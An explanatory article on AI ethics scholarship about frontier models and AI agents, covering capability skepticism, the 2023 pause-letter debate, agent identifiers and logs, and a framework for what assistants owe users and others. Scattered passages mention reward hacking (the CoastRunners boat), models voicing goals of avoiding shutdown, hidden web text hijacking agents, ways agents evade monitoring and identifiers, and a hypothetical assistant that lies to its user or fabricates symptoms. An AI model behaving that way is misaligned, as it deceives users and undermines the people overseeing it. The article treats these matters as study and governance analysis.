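# How AI Ethics Scholars Responded to AI Agents and Frontier Models after 2023

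## Who are the AI ethics scholars, and where did they stand in 2023?

AI ethics researchers study the fairness, accountability and social effects of artificial intelligence. Their field developed around systems that sort and score people, such as software that screens tenants, ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, they had to assess a different kind of product, the large language model, which produces text on almost any subject. Over the next three years, companies turned these models into AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little step-by-step human direction. Researchers' responses to agents and to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) depended a good deal on what they already believed in 2023.

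### Conferences, institutes and methods

Two annual conferences publish much of the work: the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). FAccT first met at New York University's law school in February 2018. ACM FAccT (2018) announced over 450 attendees and traced the event to a workshop on fairness in machine learning that had run for more than four years. The conference covers decisions about credit, insurance, healthcare, parole and immigration, and its research questions include whether software should make such decisions at all. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that both conferences gained prominence as deployed systems began to cause visible and documented harm.

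Several institutes work outside the universities. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year after her contested departure from the company. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) promises research rooted in communities and free of large technology firms' influence. Code for Science & Society, DAIR's organizational home, published a founding statement the same day in which Gebru wrote that AI "is not inevitable" and that its harms are preventable. Data & Society, a nonprofit, studies the social implications of AI and automation through empirical research, as its director told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023). The AI Now Institute presses governments to regulate, for instance when employers use software to set workers' pay.

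Scholars in this field audit systems from outside, read court records and procurement documents, and interview people affected by the systems. Bo and colleagues report that qualitative and participatory methods are better established here than in AI safety research. Scholars also study their own field, as when Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) examined the FAccT conference's contributions and shortcomings in *Four Years of FAccT*. These methods share a sociotechnical outlook, which treats a system as the technology together with the people, institutions and incentives around it.

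AI safety research, the neighboring field, works on keeping capable AI systems reliable, aligned with human intentions and free of catastrophic effects. Its early agenda owes much to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligent machines as a threat to human existence. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, say the two fields diagnose problems differently. If a program wrongly cuts a disabled man's care allowance, a safety researcher is likely to look for the flaw in the program's objective. An ethics scholar is likely to ask who chose that objective, whose records the agency used, and whether the man can appeal. The two groups seldom write papers together, though they share topics such as how to see inside opaque models.

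"AI ethics scholar" is a loose label. In June 2023 the FAccT executive committee issued a statement on AI harms and policy, which more than 250 members of the community eventually signed. According to VentureBeat, the early signatories included Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office. In the statement, ACM FAccT wrote that research in the field shows how to "design, audit, or resist AI systems". The field can therefore include both people who design fairer hiring tools and people who want no hiring tools at all, and they may agree on little. *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis (Johnson, 2026), describes the field's internal disputes as a debate between functionalists, who roughly would assess a model by itself, and constructivists, who would assess it only within the society that makes and uses it.

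### Two sources of capability skepticism

Capability skepticism is doubt that AI systems can do, or will soon do, what their makers claim. By 2023 it had two main written sources in the field, with quite different arguments.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the older paper. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote it with Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell had also led ethical AI research at Google, and is listed on the title page as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Much of the paper is about the drawbacks of making language models larger. It cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It also argues that a large collection of web text is not necessarily diverse. For example, OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training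 text by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of the site's American users were men.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system trained to predict a piece of text from the text around it. The paper argues that such a model has no access to meaning, however much text it processes, because languages pair form (the marks on the page) with meaning and the training data contain only form. It also cites experiments in which researchers altered tests of language understanding to remove accidental clues and showed that models had been exploiting them.

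Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's output reads as though somebody meant it because people interpret words by imagining a speaker with beliefs and intentions, and do so from habit even when there is no speaker. They call the model a stochastic parrot because it is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability and without reference to meaning. The practical danger is fluent text that nobody is accountable for. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them", an error hidden by the fluency of the translation.

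This argument concerns what goes on inside a model, and it sets no clear limit on performance. Bender and colleagues granted that language models had made "striking gains" on tests of meaning, but held that models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating form. The argument leaves open how many human tasks are of that kind, which became the main question over the next five years. The premise about training data also fits current models less well, because developers now train them on images, sound and the results of the models' own actions. Whether this supplies the missing link to meaning remains in dispute. GPT-4 did not change Bender's view. Six months after its release, the outline of her lecture slides for *ChatGP-why* (2023) still had a part on why language models don't "understand".

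The other source has little to do with linguistics. "Deployed AI systems often do not work" is the opening sentence of Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. The authors began with a public repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They then tagged each case by its cause and merged the tags into four families:

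- impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face
- engineering failures, in the design, the build or the missing safeguards
- failures after deployment, when conditions change or users do something unforeseen
- communication failures, where the seller overstates what the product does

Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. The Educational Testing Service, an American nonprofit, used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams that foreign students took in Britain, and classed 97% of the tests as suspicious. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas. A Texas cancer center spent $62 million on IBM's Watson and cancelled the contracts without getting any results.

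Raji and colleagues directed part of their criticism at fellow AI ethics researchers. They argued that fairness research often looks for the right balance between accuracy and equal treatment, which assumes that the systems are accurate to begin with. They borrowed the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the claims it attacks. They called fears of losing control over an intelligent agent "extremely premature", since a system must work at all before it can work too well. They were also somewhat skeptical of warnings about language models as propaganda machines. This is in tension with *Stochastic Parrots*, which raised the concern that extremists could fill recruitment boards with GPT-3's text.

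The 283 cases come from a repository that records only incidents, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of AI products fail. Most of the paper's examples are scoring and recognition systems that predate ChatGPT, but its demand that sellers prove their claims also applies to newer products. Raji and colleagues found existing legal tools for enforcing this demand: the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading product claim without showing that the seller meant to deceive.

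### The pause letter and the distraction argument

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. (The letter's own page gives the date as March 22, though its critics give March 28.) The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It described current systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories by March 29, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The letter's first reference was *Stochastic Parrots*.

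Its four authors replied on March 31 in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had suggested in 2021, but rejected its picture of "powerful digital minds" as hype. They wrote that the letter ignored three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. They blamed longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

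Others repeated the charge in May, when AI executives and professors signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* and said that talk of extinction distracts the public and regulators from concrete harms.

This is the distraction argument, and it has two strands. The first is that attention, money and legislative time are limited, so when speculative dangers absorb them, people whom AI already harms wait longer for redress. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan responded in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that extinction risk and present harms both deserve discussion. Whether attention to one crowds out the other is an empirical question, and the DAIR statement asserts that it does without measuring the effect. Some events that year fit the claim poorly.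 AI Now joined other civil society groups at Britain's AI Safety Summit to urge regulation of "well established harms", and Haven addressed a Senate forum with "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" in its title. Concern about frontier risk had prompted both events, and critics were heard at them, though this did not guarantee legislation.

In the other strand, the DAIR statement argues that talk of digital minds leads people to trust the output too readily and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machine. It says, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." This objection does not depend on scarcity, so it would stand even if both research programs were generously funded. It would also stand if the systems became much more capable, because a company can blame a capable system as easily as a weak one.

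The ACM FAccT statement of June was milder. Its signatories wrote that they "welcome the growing calls" to develop AI in the public interest, and that their research had long anticipated harms from systems "of all levels of complexity and capability". That wording did not commit them to the view that the systems were weak.

### Three separate doubts

These texts often run together three doubts that call for different evidence.

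A person may doubt that a language model understands what it writes. A higher test score does not refute this doubt, which is about meaning, because the doubter can always credit the score to skill with linguistic form. A person may also doubt that a product works as its seller says. Anyone with access to the product and its records can check this case by case, and may find that a fraud detector fails but a coding tool works. A third kind of doubt is about forecasts that AI will soon match people at most work or escape human control. The evidence for these forecasts is the trend so far and the reasons for expecting it to continue.

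None of these doubts implies another. A system that understands nothing might still do an accountant's job, and the warnings in *Stochastic Parrots* about mass-produced text depend on the models being good enough to fool people. Raji and colleagues did link the second doubt to the third, arguing that fear of runaway systems presupposes that the systems work. That link made sense for the products of 2021, but it weakens as more products work.

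### How capabilities grew, 2023–2026

The laboratories did not pause. Three series of measurements give an idea of what followed. All three are based on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or what effects it has.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* included an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but METR warned that its tasks no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. A correction in March 2026 had already lowered the values for recent models by up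 to 20%. These estimates also allow a model to fail half of the time, which few employers would accept.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, and its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's model of that name 167. These points don't translate directly into work done. Tests can also be faulty. In June 2026, Epoch revised FrontierMath, its own set of hard mathematics problems, and corrected errors in 42% of them.

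Scores rose most steeply on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people solve completely. The best frontier model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with its standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. Both results came from the same model on the same day, which shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model.

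All three series are evidence against the expectation that progress would stop near GPT-4. How much they bear on the other doubts depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. A puzzle score is weak evidence about understanding, and a time horizon for software tasks is no evidence about whether a state's fraud detector accuses the right people.

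## How can harm done by an AI agent be traced to someone who must answer for it?

The scholars who rejected the pause letter in 2023 held that accountability lies with a system's builders. AI agents make that principle harder to apply. An agent may run on one company's model inside another company's product, follow a customer's instructions, and cause harm on the website of a business that has never dealt with any of them. Holding anyone accountable for that harm first requires traceability, the ability to establish which system acted and who built, deployed and instructed it.

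### Agency and human responsibility

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal and later at the Centre for the Governance of AI, led four of the main papers on the problem. The earliest is *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which its 22 authors brought to FAccT in June 2023, when agents based on language models were mostly demonstrations. They drew no line between agents and other software. Instead they named four characteristics, each a matter of degree, and said that a system has more agency the more of them it combines:

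- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no person stepping in between
- goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective
- long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead

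Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic, so its user doesn't have to choose the papers but also doesn't get the chance to. A factory robot, by contrast, may run for months without an operator and still lack agency in this sense, because its actions affect only the product it makes.

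This was an unusual position for a FAccT paper. Some critics of AI had called its agency a myth that makes software look like a person, hides the often badly treated workers behind it and lets companies escape blame. Chan and colleagues strongly agreed with all these objections, but argued that people who decide in advance that software cannot have agency will fail to notice when they hand their own decisions over to it. They also disputed a common assumption in accountability research, that designers control how their systems behave. A trained system can do things that nobody specified, even when it has no bugs.

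Chan and colleagues also doubted that the frequent failures of deployed AI, which Raji and colleagues had shown, would keep agents off the market, since companies under the pressure of hype and investment had repeatedly deployed systems that did not work. They predicted only that existing methods, with more data and computing power, would produce "appreciably more agentic" systems, and the products on sale by the end of 2025 support that prediction. They also answered the complaint that such predictions make a technology seem inevitable, arguing that a person can campaign to ban certain agents and still study how to limit the damage if the campaign fails.

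Some of the harms they anticipated were already familiar at FAccT. A recommendation system trained to raise long-run engagement has an incentive to change what its users want, even though no single recommendation would look harmful. Agents could give more power to a "coding elite" of developers, executives and investors. People could also delegate so many public decisions to agents that nobody understood the reasons for them. Other harms had been described in AI safety research. A program trained to score points in the racing game CoastRunners drove in circles instead of finishing the course, because circling earned more points. The researchers feared the same kind of failure in finance or health care. They also cited evidence that further training can make a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or avoiding shutdown, but cautioned that expressing a goal differs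 from pursuing it.

On responsibility, they borrowed from the economic theory of principals and agents, in which one party delegates a task to another whose information and incentives differ. A court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee's actions cause harm. In the same way, they argued, recognizing agency in a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility" away from people. This rebuts the charge that the word "agent" excuses the company, but an injured person may still not know which company to pursue. Unlike most employees, software that fills in a web form may have no name or known company behind it.

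### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

A year later, again at FAccT, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked in *Visibility into AI Agents* what information would fill this gap and who could collect it. They distinguished several parties. Developers train the model or build other parts of the agent, such as the scaffolding (software that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools). Deployers operate the system and offer it to users, who give it instructions. Service providers run the outside sites and tools that the agent uses, such as a flight-booking website. One company can hold several of these roles, or different companies can hold them, as when Microsoft deploys models that OpenAI developed.

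The deployer can in principle see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, because the agent runs on the deployer's system. The service provider sees only the requests that reach its service. The paper's three measures record or share what each party sees.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output, such as a watermark on an image or a short header on a request to a website. It might show only that some AI agent sent the request, or it might point to a particular agent and to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, its user and its developers. The deployer attaches the identifier, and the service provider or the other party to a transaction reads it. A regulator that received complaints about a financial scam could match the identifier to the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. But a hostile user may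 remove a watermark, and an agent that clicks through a website as a person would can avoid the interface where the service expects a header.

With real-time monitoring, the deployer or the service provider checks an agent's activity as it happens, usually automatically because agents work too fast for people to follow. The check might enforce a spending cap, block a forbidden tool, or hold a large payment until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Monitoring can catch only what a rule or an anomaly detector recognizes at once, so it may miss price collusion that shows up only when someone compares many agents. It also doesn't have to keep records, and without them an investigator would have little to examine a month later. Business customers who worry about confidentiality like having no records, and some cloud companies already offered them language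 models without logs, subject to checks for abuse.

A deployer can keep activity logs of the user's instructions, the agent's calls to outside tools, the replies and any changes to the agent's stored memory. A service provider can log the requests it received and what it did with them. How long they should keep these logs depends on the harm. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens résumés, interviews candidates, hires some of them and then rates their work. Bias in such an agent might become visible only after years, or only when someone compares many companies. If the agent had started other agents to do parts of the job, an investigator would also have to combine several logs.

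### IDs that work across services

Companies already use accounts, passwords and access keys, but these may not identify an AI agent. According to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a user account separates one customer's activity from another's but does not identify the AI system, and an access key usually identifies a user or device to a single service. A request could state the system's name, but any attacker can copy that name.

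"IDs for AI Systems" proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, which is roughly one chat session with its user and history. Instances need their own IDs because two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example if one user gave harmful instructions or an attacker hijacked one of the sessions. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that plane's maintenance history as well as facts about the model. An AI system's ID would likewise hold or link to test results, certificates and earlier incidents. It could also name the instance that created this one. If a user set up an influence campaign in which one agent launched hundreds of others, each aimed at one person, an investigator could then trace them back to the source.

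Such an ID is evidence only if nobody can alter it in transit, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures guard against much of this, but they can't make the issuer honest, so the recipient must still decide whether to trust the issuer. The paper recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact real people, and favored keeping services open to agents without an ID.

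*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats IDs as part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agent. It compares agents to drivers. Training makes drivers safer, but roads also need traffic lights, and license plates tie each car to a person. The equivalent of the license plate is "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to the agent or its actions. The law does not treat an AI agent as a person, so any claim must ultimately be brought against a person or company. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, or confirm only that the agent is linked to a real person. The agent could also be linked to others besides the user, such as a manager who reviews its work or an insurer that has accepted part of the risk.

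The same paper proposes incident-reporting channels and "rollbacks", which void or undo what an agent did. A rollback may help the injured party more than a finding of fault. Rollbacks are also easier to introduce than IDs, since a company can use them even if no others do, whereas an ID is useful only once other companies recognize it.

### Decentralization, privacy and power

All these measures work best when a deployer stands between the user and the agent. Someone who runs an open model on rented or private hardware has no such intermediary, and a person planning fraud has good reason to do this. *Visibility into AI Agents* considers two substitutes. Companies that rent out computing power could ask large customers to prove that they keep records, and service providers could refuse agents that carry no identifier. Neither would reliably catch a small operation whose agent passes for a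 human visitor.

Even complete records create a privacy problem. If agents handle a person's shopping, correspondence and finances, a log of the agents' activity records much of that person's life, and a government could ask the one company that holds the log for access. Chan and colleagues therefore want more data collected for riskier activities, and want investigators to see only what they need.

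The remedies for decentralization make this worse. A handful of companies supply most rented computing power, so having them monitor their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If banks and shops accepted agents only from approved deployers, users would have to accept those deployers' terms, including excessive logging. AI ethics scholars had long criticized this concentration of power, which a proposal for accountability could increase. The paper suggests requiring identifiers only for risky services and giving free certificates to people who run their own agents, much as the nonprofit Let's Encrypt issues free security certificates to websites. These ideas would reduce the problem, but a free certificate that anyone can get also reveals less about its holder. The paper also concedes that people harmed by agents may lack the power to act on the information.

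### From records to causes: a wrong purchase

Investigators need to establish why an incident happened as well as what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the possible causes into system factors (choices in design and development), contextual factors (such as the tools and web pages the agent encountered), and "cognitive errors" (failures in how the agent processed information or selected an action). If hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent, the text is a contextual factor, and the lack of a filter to catch it is a system factor. System and contextual factors give rise to the cognitive error, which is the cause closest to the harm. Tracing the error back to them helps prevent an investigation from stopping at "the AI made a mistake".

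Investigating an agent may even have an advantage over investigating a person. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design an agent to record its activity automatically and in detail. It also warns that agents remain black boxes and operate too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring.

Suppose the owner of a café tells an AI agent to order twelve water filters for at most $300. The agent looks up the part in one vendor's online catalog and buys it through a second vendor's checkout. Before paying, the agent displays "12 water filters" and the owner presses "approve". Twelve cases arrive, containing 144 filters and costing $2,900, and the second vendor refuses a refund. The café owner is the user, the company that sells the agent is the deployer, and the laboratory that trained the model inside it is the developer.

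| Record | About the user | About the deployer | About the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog vendor's log | A search, perhaps by an unnamed visitor | Nothing, unless the request carries an identifier | Nothing |
| Checkout vendor's log | The account, payment card and delivery address | Nothing, unless the request carries an identifier | Nothing |
| Signed ID on both requests | That one session made both requests; the owner's name only for authorized parties | Its name and a contact | The model and its maker, if the ID links to them |
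| Deployer's activity log | The exact instruction and the approval | Whether its software passed on the $300 limit, and what it displayed before payment | Which model ran, what text it received and what it returned |
| Incident reports from other customers | Whether others gave similar instructions | Whether the fault recurs in this product | Whether the fault recurs in other products with the same model |

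From the vendors' logs alone, the owner appears to have ordered twelve cases and then changed their mind. The catalog vendor cannot tell that its visitor and the other vendor's buyer were the same agent. A signed ID connects the two requests, so the owner or a court can see where to ask next.

The deployer's log can then show where the error occurred. If the owner typed "twelve cases", the mistake was the owner's, although the $300 limit should still have stopped the order. If the scaffolding dropped the limit before the model received it, the deployer has to explain why. If the model received both the limit and a correct listing and ordered the cases anyway, the developer and the deployer both face questions, the deployer because it had no check on the total. If the catalog listed a case under the item number of a single filter, much of the fault lies with a vendor who is not the user, deployer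 or developer.

More than one of these may be true, and how to divide the $2,900 depends on contracts and the law, which logs can't settle. The best evidence also belongs to a company that it may incriminate. A deployer that keeps few logs protects both its customers' privacy and its own position in a dispute, and an outsider can't easily tell which was the motive.

### What companies disclose

The AI Agent Index, a public database in which researchers document agents on the market, gives some idea of how many of these records an outsider could count on. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers said a good deal about what their agents could do and little about safety. The second, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used general-purpose agents, as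 of December 31, 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, which made 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them.

Only one of the 30 agents in the index, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests cryptographically, so the checkout vendor in the café case would have had a signature to check only if the order came from that agent. Seven agents publish stable labels and network addresses, which also let a website verify where a request came from. Six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome-like browser. For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

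Records for the user are uneven too. Ten agents provide a detailed trace of their actions, while twelve offer no usage monitoring or only notify customers when they reach a limit. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously have none. Only four come with a safety report on the agent itself. The others at best rely on a report about the underlying model, which covers little of what happens once a company adds tools, memory and permissions.

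Nearly all the agents depend on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so most products involve at least two companies. Staufer and colleagues describe how this makes it harder to hold any one company accountable. For example, HubSpot lets businesses build their own agents from templates. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the OpenAI model, so each can truthfully say that it didn't control part of the agent.

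Some companies also dispute that an agent should identify itself. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that an assistant fetching content for a user works "just like a human assistant" and need not obey the instructions websites give to automated crawlers. Amazon objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and sued Perplexity in 2025. Perplexity's comparison holds only in part. A shop does not ask customers who sent them, but a human assistant who orders 144 filters by mistake is, unlike an agent, a person the shop can find and question.

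An empty entry in the index means the researchers found no public information, so the company may still keep good records privately. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally. Because the selection rules changed between editions, the two sets of figures cannot show whether disclosure improved.

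### The person who pressed "approve"

When records are thin, the easiest person to identify is the one who was closest to the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system similarly absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to take over without warning, after years in which automation had done most of the flying. The pilots did make serious errors, but Elish argued that people paid much more attention to those errors than to a design that left the crew to take over when flying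 was most difficult.

The café owner's click on "approve" could work the same way. How much blame the owner deserves for it depends on how closely people can oversee an agent in practice. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied this among software developers, who should be better at it than most people. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 people who used coding agents at work at least weekly, twelve of them daily. They asked what each person did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into themes.

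Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They seldom watched the agent at work. Afterwards they reviewed the results, which many found hard because they had not written the code and there was so much of it. After each correction they felt they had to review everything again, in case the agent had changed something else.

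To cope, they took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's own summary of its changes. When the subject was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another could not say which model the agent used, because a different team had set it up.

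Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can check, rather than as laziness. The study can't show how common the shortcuts are. It had only 17 participants, twelve of whom worked at the same technology company as the researchers. The participants described their own habits, which no one observed, and mostly gave their agents small tasks. But they were experienced people in well-funded companies, and the researchers expect others to find oversight harder.

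Some of the oversight was real. One participant read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, and needed to be able to explain it to colleagues. A reviewer with that much control can fairly carry some of the responsibility. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the requirement to conflict with the shortcuts they found. If a log records only "approved", nobody can tell from it whether the reviewer read carefully or skimmed. In the café example, such a log would count against the owner, unless the deployer had also kept the on-screen message, which mentioned neither cases nor the price.

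## What does an AI assistant that acts for a user owe to the user and to others?

Logs and identifiers can show who instructed an agent and where it departed from the instruction, but judging whether it acted wrongly also requires a standard for what it should have done. In April 2024, a large group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed one for AI assistants in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) ask whose interests an assistant should serve when its user, its developer and other people want different things. The lead author, Iason Gabriel, works on the philosophy of AI at Google DeepMind. In *Iason Gabriel*, TIME called the 274-page paper perhaps the most comprehensive look yet, from inside a leading AI company, at the limits that more autonomous AI should have.

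### A definition by function

Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. To book a restaurant, for example, the assistant might ask about cuisine, check the user's calendar, search the web and fill in the booking form.

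The definition is based on what developers intend the system to do, whether or not it can do it. Similarly, a sales assistant who recommends products badly is still a sales assistant. An AI assistant that sends an email its user didn't want is therefore a malfunctioning assistant. Under a definition based on capability, it would not count as an assistant, and a study of assistants would leave out such failures. Because the assistant acts "on a user's behalf", it may choose the steps, but the goals should come from the user.

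### The claims of four parties

Much earlier work on alignment, or getting AI systems to act on suitable instructions or values, considered one agent and one person or group. Gabriel and colleagues consider four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who don't use assistants.

They count an assistant as aligned with its user if it benefits users "when they ask to be benefitted, in the way they expect to be benefitted". This is narrower than doing whatever would be best for the user. People who relied on a well-meaning assistant to decide that for them could lose control of their own lives. It also differs from giving people whatever they click on, since clicks can reflect bad information or habits they regret.

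Assistants should also be "loyal but not too loyal", because a user may want something that harms others. Under an influential earlier framework, AI assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and colleagues agree that this framework worked well for chatbots, but argue that it gives too little guidance when helping one person harms another.

Suppose a man notices that a mole on his back has changed shape. The wait for a skin specialist is four months, but a clinic posts cancelled appointments online each morning. It keeps a few for urgent cases and gives the rest to whoever books first. The man tells his AI assistant to book him the earliest appointment it can. Gabriel and colleagues list six ways an assistant can favor one party too much at another's expense, and each could happen here.

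| Party favored | Party that loses | What could happen at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | To finish the task sooner, the assistant falsely tells the man that only one time is left |
| Assistant | Society | To finish the task sooner, it talks him into exaggerating his symptoms |
| User | Society | On his orders, it reports bleeding that never happened and takes an urgent appointment |
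| Developer | User | It sends him to a more expensive clinic that pays the developer a commission |
| Developer | Society | The developer reserves blocks of appointments for its subscribers, and some go unused |
| Society | User | To save public money, the assistant hides appointments to which he is entitled |

An assistant can also harm the user or society without benefiting anyone, for example if a software error cancels the appointment he already had.

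The assistant owes the man honest help with what he asked for. It owes the other patients a fair chance at the appointments, and it owes the clinic true information. The developer can also claim room to run a business, but this claim is weaker. Gabriel and colleagues note that strong privacy protections might make an assistant unprofitable by depriving its developer of valuable data, but that the assistant could still be aligned. They assume that such systems have no moral standing, so the assistant itself is owed nothing, and its goals matter only because they can lead it to treat people badly.

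On this account, the assistant does nothing wrong if it finds a free appointment at 9:20, enters the symptoms as the man described them and books it. Somebody else loses the appointment, but an assistant may favor its user to some degree. Inventing the bleeding is plainly wrong. A harder case is an assistant that tells no lies and breaks none of the clinic's rules, but checks the clinic's page every second, so that nobody booking by hand can compete. Whether it favors the man too much depends on principles that, according to Gabriel and colleagues, should come from a fair process of public deliberation. Without that deliberation, their account identifies who has grounds for complaint but doesn't settle the dispute. The clinic could settle it by ranking every patient by medical need, so that booking speed would no longer matter.

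### Trust and privacy

The man has to trust the assistant in two ways. Competence trust is confidence that it can do the job, and alignment trust is confidence that it, or its developer, is acting in his interest. In one of the paper's examples, a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, but it is designed to favor airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The user can't tell this from the conversation.

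Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because it has no motives or commitments that it could betray. Gabriel and colleagues use "trust" more loosely, but accept that the objection is useful for drawing attention to the people who built the machine. They want developers to publish claims about their assistants precise enough for others to test, since a user with good evidence needs less trust. They also want auditors and regulators outside the company, because its internal ethics processes may "lack real teeth".

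They follow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on privacy. She argues that the setting determines whether it is right to pass on information. A patient's medical history can go to a team of doctors the patient has never met, but not to the patient's coworkers. A fixed list of sensitive facts would therefore be a poor guide for an assistant. In the mole case, the assistant should include a family history of skin cancer on the clinic's form, but probably not past treatment for depression. When it asks the man's employer for the morning off, it only needs to say that he is unavailable.

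Gabriel and colleagues warn that an assistant can share too little information about its user as well as too much. If it detects that the user has collapsed, it should give the emergency services the user's location and relevant medical history. But people may disagree about sharing information even in emergencies, since members of some marginalized communities have reason to be wary of agents of the state. An assistant may also infer facts the user never disclosed, such as sexual orientation, and may get them wrong.

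Differential privacy is a technical protection that makes it harder to extract personal details from a model, but it doesn't help an assistant decide what to tell the clinic. Developers add noise during training so that the model would behave almost identically if they left out any one person's data. More noise gives stronger protection but makes the model less useful.

### Unequal access

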